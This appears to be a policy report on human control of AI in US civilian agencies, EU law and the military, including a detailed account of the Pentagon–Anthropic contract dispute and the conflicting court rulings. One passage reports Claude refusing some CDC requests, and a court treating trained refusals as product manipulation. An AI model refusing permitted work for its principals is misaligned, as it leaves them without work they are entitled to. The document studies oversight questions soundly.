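The number of uses an agency calls high-impact is also hard to interpret. Agencies other than the Defense Department and the intelligence services reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. These agencies varied widely in how many uses they labelled high-impact. The Labor Department listed just one, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The department may have few dangerous systems, or it may read the definition narrowly.

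### Neutrality in every contract

In December 2025 OMB showed that it can put a requirement into nearly every AI contract. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, requires contracts for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to address two principles: models must be truthful when users seek facts, and politically neutral. The rule applies however an agency intends to use the model, with an exception for national security systems. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff about these duties.

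M-26-04 directs agencies to make the relevant contract terms material to payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It mentions human accountability in one sentence, as a result of following this and earlier rules, and does not require a human reviewer or a way to override the AI. Agencies can choose to ask for a model that cites its sources, which could help reviewers.

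OMB wrote detailed instructions for checking a model's neutrality but left each agency to work out what human oversight would be suitable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because M-25-22 already requires contract terms on high-impact uses, and a tool that drafts press releases has little need for an override.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act describes what a reviewer needs in more detail. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and benefit offices use to make decisions about people. The vendor must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system.

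Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles address information, competence and authority, but not the time reviewers have for each case, unless a court decides that a reviewer with ten seconds per case lacks the necessary support.

Article 14 applies to vendors, so European buyers will receive override functions whether or not they ask for them. Demand is easier to observe under Article 26, because buyers can do more than it clearly requires, as a bank does when it gives its reviewers half an hour for each loan.

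None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Mondaq's *AI regulatory update for energy*, written before the change took effect, suggests that regulators may be less forgiving because companies have had more time to prepare. Until December 2027, a company that wants an override in its hiring software has to ask for it or rely on other laws.

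Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

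Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations may be tempted to add a person who approves everything. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Having a clerk at the lender who follows the score therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside Article 22. Because the ruling concerns how much influence the score has, it is much closer to a test of meaningful control than a rule that someone must be present would be.

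### California

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises a similar problem. Suppose a warehouse's software proposes 50 dismissals and a manager approves the list in five minutes. The manager has spent about six seconds on each worker, but the AI hasn't formally acted alone. Such a ban protects workers only if the law, or the officials who enforce it, require the manager to examine other evidence, such as attendance records and the worker's own account.

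Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, wider bill in October 2025, which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed. That bill combined a duty to let people decide with duties to notify workers about AI tools, and Newsom objected to applying the notification duties to harmless software. Employer opposition to letting people decide would count against the claim, but opposition to the whole bill can't show how many employers objected to that part.

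### What legally required demand shows

Buyers who want human control may still need a law to get it. The two rival insurers described earlier would both be better off with a binding rule, but neither would keep reviewing without one. A legal requirement can therefore reflect what buyers want collectively as well as override what they want individually.

Companies that want a rule requiring human review can be expected to support it when a legislature considers it. If they oppose it, they may think review isn't worth the cost even when their rivals have to pay for it too. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules is weak evidence of whether companies want human review, because those rules also require paperwork and technical assessments that a company might want to delay even if it strongly favours review.

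OMB's rules are better evidence of demand for AI tools that keep employees in control than rules imposed on reluctant companies, because the government wrote them for its own agencies. The Trump administration has pushed agencies to use more AI, yet M-25-21 kept much of the approach of the Biden-era memorandum it replaced. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, saw this as a sign of growing consensus. However, this demand comes from the centre of government, while the OPM advice and Homeland Security's waiver power suggest that the agencies using the tools want more freedom from the rules.

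Anex-Ries also expects the federal rules to influence what companies build. If vendors add overrides and logs for government customers, private buyers may get them at little extra cost. Lee's prediction about the tools could then come true even in industries where few buyers asked for these functions. Organisations would still have to pay for employees with enough time to use them.

Legal demand can also disappear for reasons unrelated to whether human review works. Lawmakers delayed the EU duties on hiring and credit by 16 months, and M-26-04 expires after two years unless OMB extends it. A company that expects a rule to change may prefer a product that lets it turn off human approval.

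### Reviewers without authority

The FedScoop opinion article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* argues that agencies often care more about whether a reviewer exists than whether that person can challenge the system. It recommends deciding who is responsible before an agency uses the system, with procedures for escalating problems, records for auditors, and named officials who can override or suspend it.

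Such officials could address a fault that affects many cases, whereas an override changes only one decision. Suppose a caseworker in the invented city notices that the tool recommends refusing everyone who lives in a hostel. The caseworker can reject these recommendations, but colleagues may accept them. A better contract would let any caseworker pause recommendations for hostel residents and require a named official to investigate before the tool resumes making them.

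M-25-21 encourages agencies to let the people accountable for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. They probably understand the work well, but they may miss their targets if they suspend the tool. An official outside the benefits department would have less reason to keep a faulty tool running. An independent reviewer must examine the agency's assessment of the system's effects, but the official who receives the reviewer's concerns can still accept the risk.

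Review time is harder to guarantee because it costs money every year. At 12 minutes each, reviewing all 30,000 housing claims takes 6,000 hours, which is a year's work for four caseworkers if each has 1,500 hours for reviews. If budget cuts leave only two caseworkers, they must halve the time for each claim or leave half the claims waiting. The US Department of Agriculture seems to face this pressure. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that one of the department's IT officials considers human review unsustainable with fewer staff. This is only one official's view, but it fits the prediction that organisations will drop review as its cost rises.

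A vendor can make a shortage of caseworkers hard to hide by limiting how many claims each one reviews. The limit of 35 claims a day in the table allows about 12 minutes per claim in a seven-hour day. When caseworkers reach the limit, the system stops making recommendations and a queue forms, so managers can't quietly cut the time to six minutes. They could ask the vendor to raise the limit, but that would leave a record. The queue also harms families waiting for money they may need for rent.

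The city could reduce that harm by requiring review only before a refusal. If the tool recommends refusing a fifth of the claims, reviewing those would take 1,200 hours a year, less than one caseworker's time. Approved families would get their money sooner, but the city would have to accept some mistaken payments. It would give up human control over approvals, where mistakes do less damage to claimants, and fund proper review of refusals, because claimants who are wrongly refused could lose their homes.

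The clauses also need someone to enforce them. The contract is between the city and the vendor, so they can agree to remove the daily limit if both find it inconvenient, and neither the caseworkers nor the claimants can normally object. M-25-21 likewise creates no rights for the public, which leaves enforcement to OMB and the agencies. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a person who has lost a loan or a job can challenge the decision, and a court can examine what the human reviewer actually did.

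## What armed forces require in directives and doctrine

Armed forces can lose far more from a bad decision than a benefits office can, but they can also lose more from a slow one. Their own rules are therefore a hard test of whether organisations will insist on human control. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons at the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

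### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the military to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Because this is a rule about design, a weapon can comply if it gives people the opportunity to use their judgement. The rule also covers the use of force as a whole, so a commander can exercise that judgement beforehand, by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target, and nobody has to approve each strike.

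The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous system attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive permits both. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop for the choice of target, an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon has a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons may have nobody watching.

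There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. An officer who spends an hour limiting a weapon to a stretch of empty sea, a set period and one class of warship may exercise more judgement than an operator who approves a new target every ten seconds. The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended, and otherwise to stop or request an operator's input.

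But someone who wanted to release the same weapon near a town could also call the level of human judgement appropriate, and the directive gives a reviewer no standard for disputing that. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating the phrase from 2012 without clarifying it.

The directive partly meets the conditions for meaningful control. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and the controls must let operators activate and deactivate the weapon's functions. Operators must also receive clear feedback on the system's status, although this may show that the weapon is working without showing whether it has found a military target. The directive gives the least attention to time. Operators of supervised weapons must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, which implies they have some time to react,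 but the directive sets no minimum.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part both times. The third official is the head of research for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets.

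These officials have considerable control over which weapons the United States owns, but they review designs rather than individual attacks. If they approve a drone and the army buys 10,000, each drone may choose its own targets without another senior review, unless the army substantially changes the software, the targets or the places where it uses the drones.

The following invented cases show how the directive divides weapons.

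| Case | Category | Senior review? | Does a person select each target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator marks one truck, and a drone follows it and chooses when to strike | Semi-autonomous | No | Yes |
| An operator selects one formation of tanks, and missiles divide the tanks among themselves | Semi-autonomous | No | Only the formation |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | No |
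| A drone searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Autonomous | Yes, twice | No |
| Software ranks 120 people as targets for crewed aircraft | Probably not a weapon system | No | Only if other rules require it |

The gun needs no senior review because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Both apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but equipment includes aircraft with pilots inside. The directive also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers.

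The last row matters more for AI tools that armed forces buy today. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it probably doesn't cover decision-support tools that propose targets for people to attack. It also excludes cyber operations, which could cut off a hospital's electricity. It binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic pointed out in 2023 that it doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones abroad.

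A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require troops to use them that way. Commanders may not switch to autonomous use without the required approval. But human control then depends on people following a rule, which a headquarters can change much faster than it can replace its weapons.

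The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Weapons must still allow for human judgement, but the senior reviewers no longer check that they do. Pressure to give weapons more autonomy is also likely to be greatest at such times.

The directive has therefore always restricted autonomous weapons less than its critics and some of its defenders believe. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite clarified the procedures without imposing any major new limits on developing such weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who told reporters in 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That statement doesn't match the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

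### The memorandum of June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't mention the directive's phrase about human judgment, so the department could keep, define or delete it. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

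The deadline fell in early September. In late July, Tan described the update as pending, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force. The department revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, and could have done the same with the directive.

The memorandum requires a weaker kind of human control than a person in the loop. AI systems must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A commander who discovers a mistaken strike and changes the software before the next one has taken corrective action. This oversight is useful, but it does not prevent the deaths caused by the first strike.

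The White House memorandum is more exact about vendors. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant temporary waivers. The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its model Claude. If a vendor built in an approval step that commanders couldn't remove, the government might well treat that step as preventing the system's use. The government's demand for control over suppliers could then reduce what an individual operator can refuse.

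Other parts of the memorandum help employees more. Agencies must train staff in the limits of AI systems and write a policy for AI in national security that follows OMB's rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". Those rules require human oversight of high-impact uses, so national security staff could gain some of the protections that civilian agencies already have, though they could gain very few if their agencies decide that most of the rules are not appropriate.

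Congress could settle the wording itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the senior review into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the bill would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon supply monitoring data and record how it selected its targets.

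This specification is much better than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a tester could check each item. It still describes a person on the loop, since a weapon could attack before anyone approved the attack. The committee also wanted the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A less detailed House version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain.

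Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about an update because the military will want reliable weapons. This resembles Lee's argument that organisations protect themselves from costly mistakes. But commanders have less need for a person to check a weapon that reliably does what they intend. Horowitz thought Congress could make a difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law.

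### Nuclear weapons

Governments' clearest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. US defence legislation for the 2025 fiscal year made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action.

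These commitments are weaker than they sound. The statement by Biden and Xi is not a treaty and gives neither country a way to inspect the other's systems. The American provision states a policy but creates no penalty. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article by a former chief AI officer of a US intelligence agency, points to a third commitment, which was made in Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and banned AI-controlled launches. Trump's memorandum rescinded that document and its associated guidance. The published replacement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it called for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

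Presidents have strong reasons to keep the decision to launch missiles for themselves, as Aghion and Tirole's model of authority would predict, and they give up very little by promising to do so. So the United States does not necessarily plan to let AI launch missiles now.

As in Petrov's case, the harder question is who controls the information that reaches national leaders. A president might keep sole authority over a launch while software determines which alarms are credible and ranks the possible responses, leaving the president four minutes to choose. The Senate committee's bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but Liang notes that it omits the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed.

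### Campaign planning and targeting

Public rules are much vaguer about campaign planning. The department's 2020 ethical principles for AI require staff to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", but Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to planning software unless it is part of a weapon system. The Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercised appropriate judgement. As NOTUS observes, the bill doesn't describe that judgement, so a general who approves a plan after reading a two-page AI summary might meet the requirement.

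Targeting connects such plans to individual attacks. Much of the work is operational, because staff decide what to attack, in what order and with which weapons, but a decision to strike a particular building is tactical. The US military's joint targeting doctrine guides both kinds of decision. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished version that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

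According to the report, the doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

These passages describe what may happen and don't authorise a commander to use a particular weapon. It is also unclear which actions AI would initiate. It might send a surveillance drone to photograph a suspected launcher, where a mistake might waste an hour of flying time, or it might fire at the launcher, which could kill people. But the reference to completely autonomous systems shows that military planners take seriously the possibility of removing people from more than the harmless steps. They give speed and competition as the reasons,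 as Bengio and colleagues predicted.

The doctrine also warns that autonomous systems pose "serious moral and legal dilemmas", that commanders must avoid relying too much on AI without human oversight, and that automation doesn't replace human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, which gives them a reason to check the AI's work but not the staff or time to do so.

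When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes the future.

However, the official's statement is accurate only if older automation doesn't count as AI. The navy's Phalanx gun, for example, can detect and fire at incoming missiles by itself once its crew puts it in automatic mode. The word "critical" also leaves the department to decide which decisions need a person. An official statement to a journalist is much weaker evidence than a written rule that binds commanders.

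AI could better inform human judgement. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that they hoped for more automated checks, such as software that compares a proposed target with public maps and flags anomalies for a person to review. For example, it might flag a building that military records list as a barracks but a map shows as a school. A buyer who wanted meaningful control would ask for this kind of tool and for a rule that nobody may strike a flagged building until a named officer has resolved the discrepancy.

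### Drones and air defence

Human approval is hardest to keep at the moment of attack. The directive's exemptions allow for this in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to respond to a group of missiles. The exemptions are limited to defence and to equipment targets, and they require an operator who can intervene. This is roughly the compromise that follows from the earlier calculation about the radar and the friendly drone.

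The department has since pushed harder to reduce delays. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need.

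The memo concerns who may field a system and doesn't change the rules on when troops may fire. It also improves accountability, because a commander can challenge a signed refusal. But it makes refusal more work than approval, and officials may become as reluctant to refuse systems as Polish employment advisers were to make overrides. A balanced rule would require the same signature from an official who approves a system that later fails.

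Two days later Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Its mission, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap machines. The command should start work by October 2027.

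The mission statement doesn't mention human judgement, but this doesn't prove that the command will neglect it, because Directive 3000.09 would still apply and a mission statement has room for only a few aims. Even so, the cost exchange makes it harder to have a person approve each attack. If each drone needs its own operator to approve its attacks, 1,000 drones in the air need 1,000 operators. If each operator supervises 50 drones, the command needs only 20 operators, but each drone gets slightly more than a second of its operator's attention per minute.

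### What the department asks suppliers for

Purchasing documents show which of these principles the department turns into requirements for suppliers. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, invited companies to propose a system for testing AI models. Peck, writing in Military Times, quotes a requirement that the system compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together, including the workload on the people.

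This request treats the value of a human reviewer as something to measure, and a good test could show that some reviewers add nothing. The result would depend on the scoring. In an invented example, AI alone finds 92 of 100 missile launchers but mistakes six civilian lorries for launchers, while a mixed team finds 85 and mistakes one lorry. A headquarters that counted only the launchers found would choose AI alone, but it would choose the team if it penalised the mistaken lorries heavily enough. The request is therefore for evidence about human involvement, which could lead the department to keep reviewers or to remove them.

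The Pentagon's Instruction 8430.01, which took effect in September 2026, sets rules for military software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified and remain accountable for it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that approved AI services must let designated authorities audit their use.

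The department explicitly requires a human in the loop for software review. It can probably do so because software review fits Lee's argument well. A programmer can spend an afternoon checking a change without the delay losing a battle, tests help reveal faults, and a missed fault could disable thousands of machines. But the instruction doesn't guarantee the programmer enough time for the review, so a rushed approval would still comply.

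In autumn 2026 the department also issued standard contract language on "unbiased AI" to implement the OMB rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. According to MeriTalk, vendors may have to supply documentation about their models and must respond within 15 business days to a written notice about an output that seems to break the rules. The documentation might help a reviewer understand how a model fails, but the clauses don't specify who may act on a model's output.

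| Document | What it requires | Must a person approve before the system acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons that allow "appropriate" human judgement | No |
| June 2026 memorandum | The ability to monitor and correct AI systems | No |
| Call for a test system | A comparison of people, AI and mixed teams | Not addressed |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Human approval of AI changes to critical software | Yes, for those changes |
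| Contract language on unbiased AI | Documentation and a reply to complaints within 15 business days | Not addressed |

The department thus has a stricter approval rule for changing a weapon's software than for the weapon's selection of targets. The two rules partly complement each other, because careful software review reduces an autonomous weapon's later errors, but programmers can't foresee every setting where the weapon will operate.

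Rules also have to reach the people who write requirements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment.

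Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage, so the staffing figures are stronger evidence. The group that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those positions were filled in February 2026, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished from a formal instruction. If the department badly wanted its suppliers to follow the principles, it would probably have put them in every specification and hired people to check.

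### Other countries and the United Nations

American allies use similar language. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but lets people provide it by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. NATO's 2021 principles call for appropriate judgement, clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither policy requires a person to approve every attack.

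China has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but its 2022 proposal to the UN talks defined them narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. An off switch would take a weapon outside that definition, even if nobody had time to use it. Israel's military has described a stricter procedure for its target lists, in which analysts must examine each proposed target independently. That would give the analysts real influence over the decision if they had enough time and evidence.

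UN secretary-general António Guterres has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", as NDTV reports, and wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a convention on conventional arms that normally works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Their expert group was due to report in 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement, but the talks had not produced a binding treaty by that autumn. A 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". If a treaty adopted those words without defining them, each government could decide which contexts required a person to approve an attack.

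## A contract dispute: the Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The limit on weapons would have kept people involved in decisions to kill, so the case shows how one very large buyer reacted when a vendor insisted on some human control.

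### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin recounts the Pentagon's history with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m to build AI into its work. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for other customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the military policy had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

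The Pentagon accepted these limits at first, and gave Anthropic a Top Secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon then told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

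Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. His argument about weapons depends on Claude's error rate, so it would weaken as the model improved. However, Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

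On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei. According to Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

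Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He issued formal designations under two laws in early March.

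Even then the two sides kept negotiating. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close". The military continued to use Claude in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Two courts, two laws

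Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the newer of the two laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| | Judge Lin, California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can create a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
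| Did Anthropic create one? | No | Yes |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain upheld, 2–1 |

The government told Lin that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see what military users ask. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government was left with the claim that officials couldn't trust Anthropic, which they had based partly on the company's statements to the press.

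Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had punished the company without first giving it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and the government later worked with the company on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity capabilities.

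Lin's ruling gives vendors limited power. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". It could refuse to buy any product that came with a limit on autonomous weapons, but it couldn't punish Anthropic for defending that limit in public.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, emphasised that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In his view, this training "manipulates" the product, whatever the motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions".

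By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The judges also interpreted two incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The second incident involved a military operation abroad, which RedState identifies as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In the majority's view, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the operation left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when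 needed. Lin described a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

On the First Amendment, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for AI safety for years and kept doing business with it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also accepted that Hegseth could make what it called a "clean break" instead of examining Claude's uses system by system.

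Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to counter hostile or deceptive acts such as foreign sabotage, and that the majority had ignored the words around "manipulate". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

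Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the petition on November 18. Two days later it was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider bans, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On November 20 Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

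### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic broke down. Its contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems", or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to a July 2026 statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last restriction goes further than anything Anthropic is known to have asked for. It could cover decisions to kill, but also decisions such as cutting off a soldier's medical benefits.

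OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier described the arrangement differently. He said the company would limit autonomous killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints instead of protections written into the contract, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. The contracts may have changed between February and July, or OpenAI may have summarised the same terms in two ways.

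| Terms | Uses they exclude | Do they require a person to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for the military | Lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Some human part in lethal force, with no standard for the review |
| OpenAI's contracts, as OpenAI described them in July 2026 | Directing autonomous weapons, mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions | Apparently yes for high-stakes decisions, with no published standard for the review |
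| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause | Unlawful uses | Only where the law already does |

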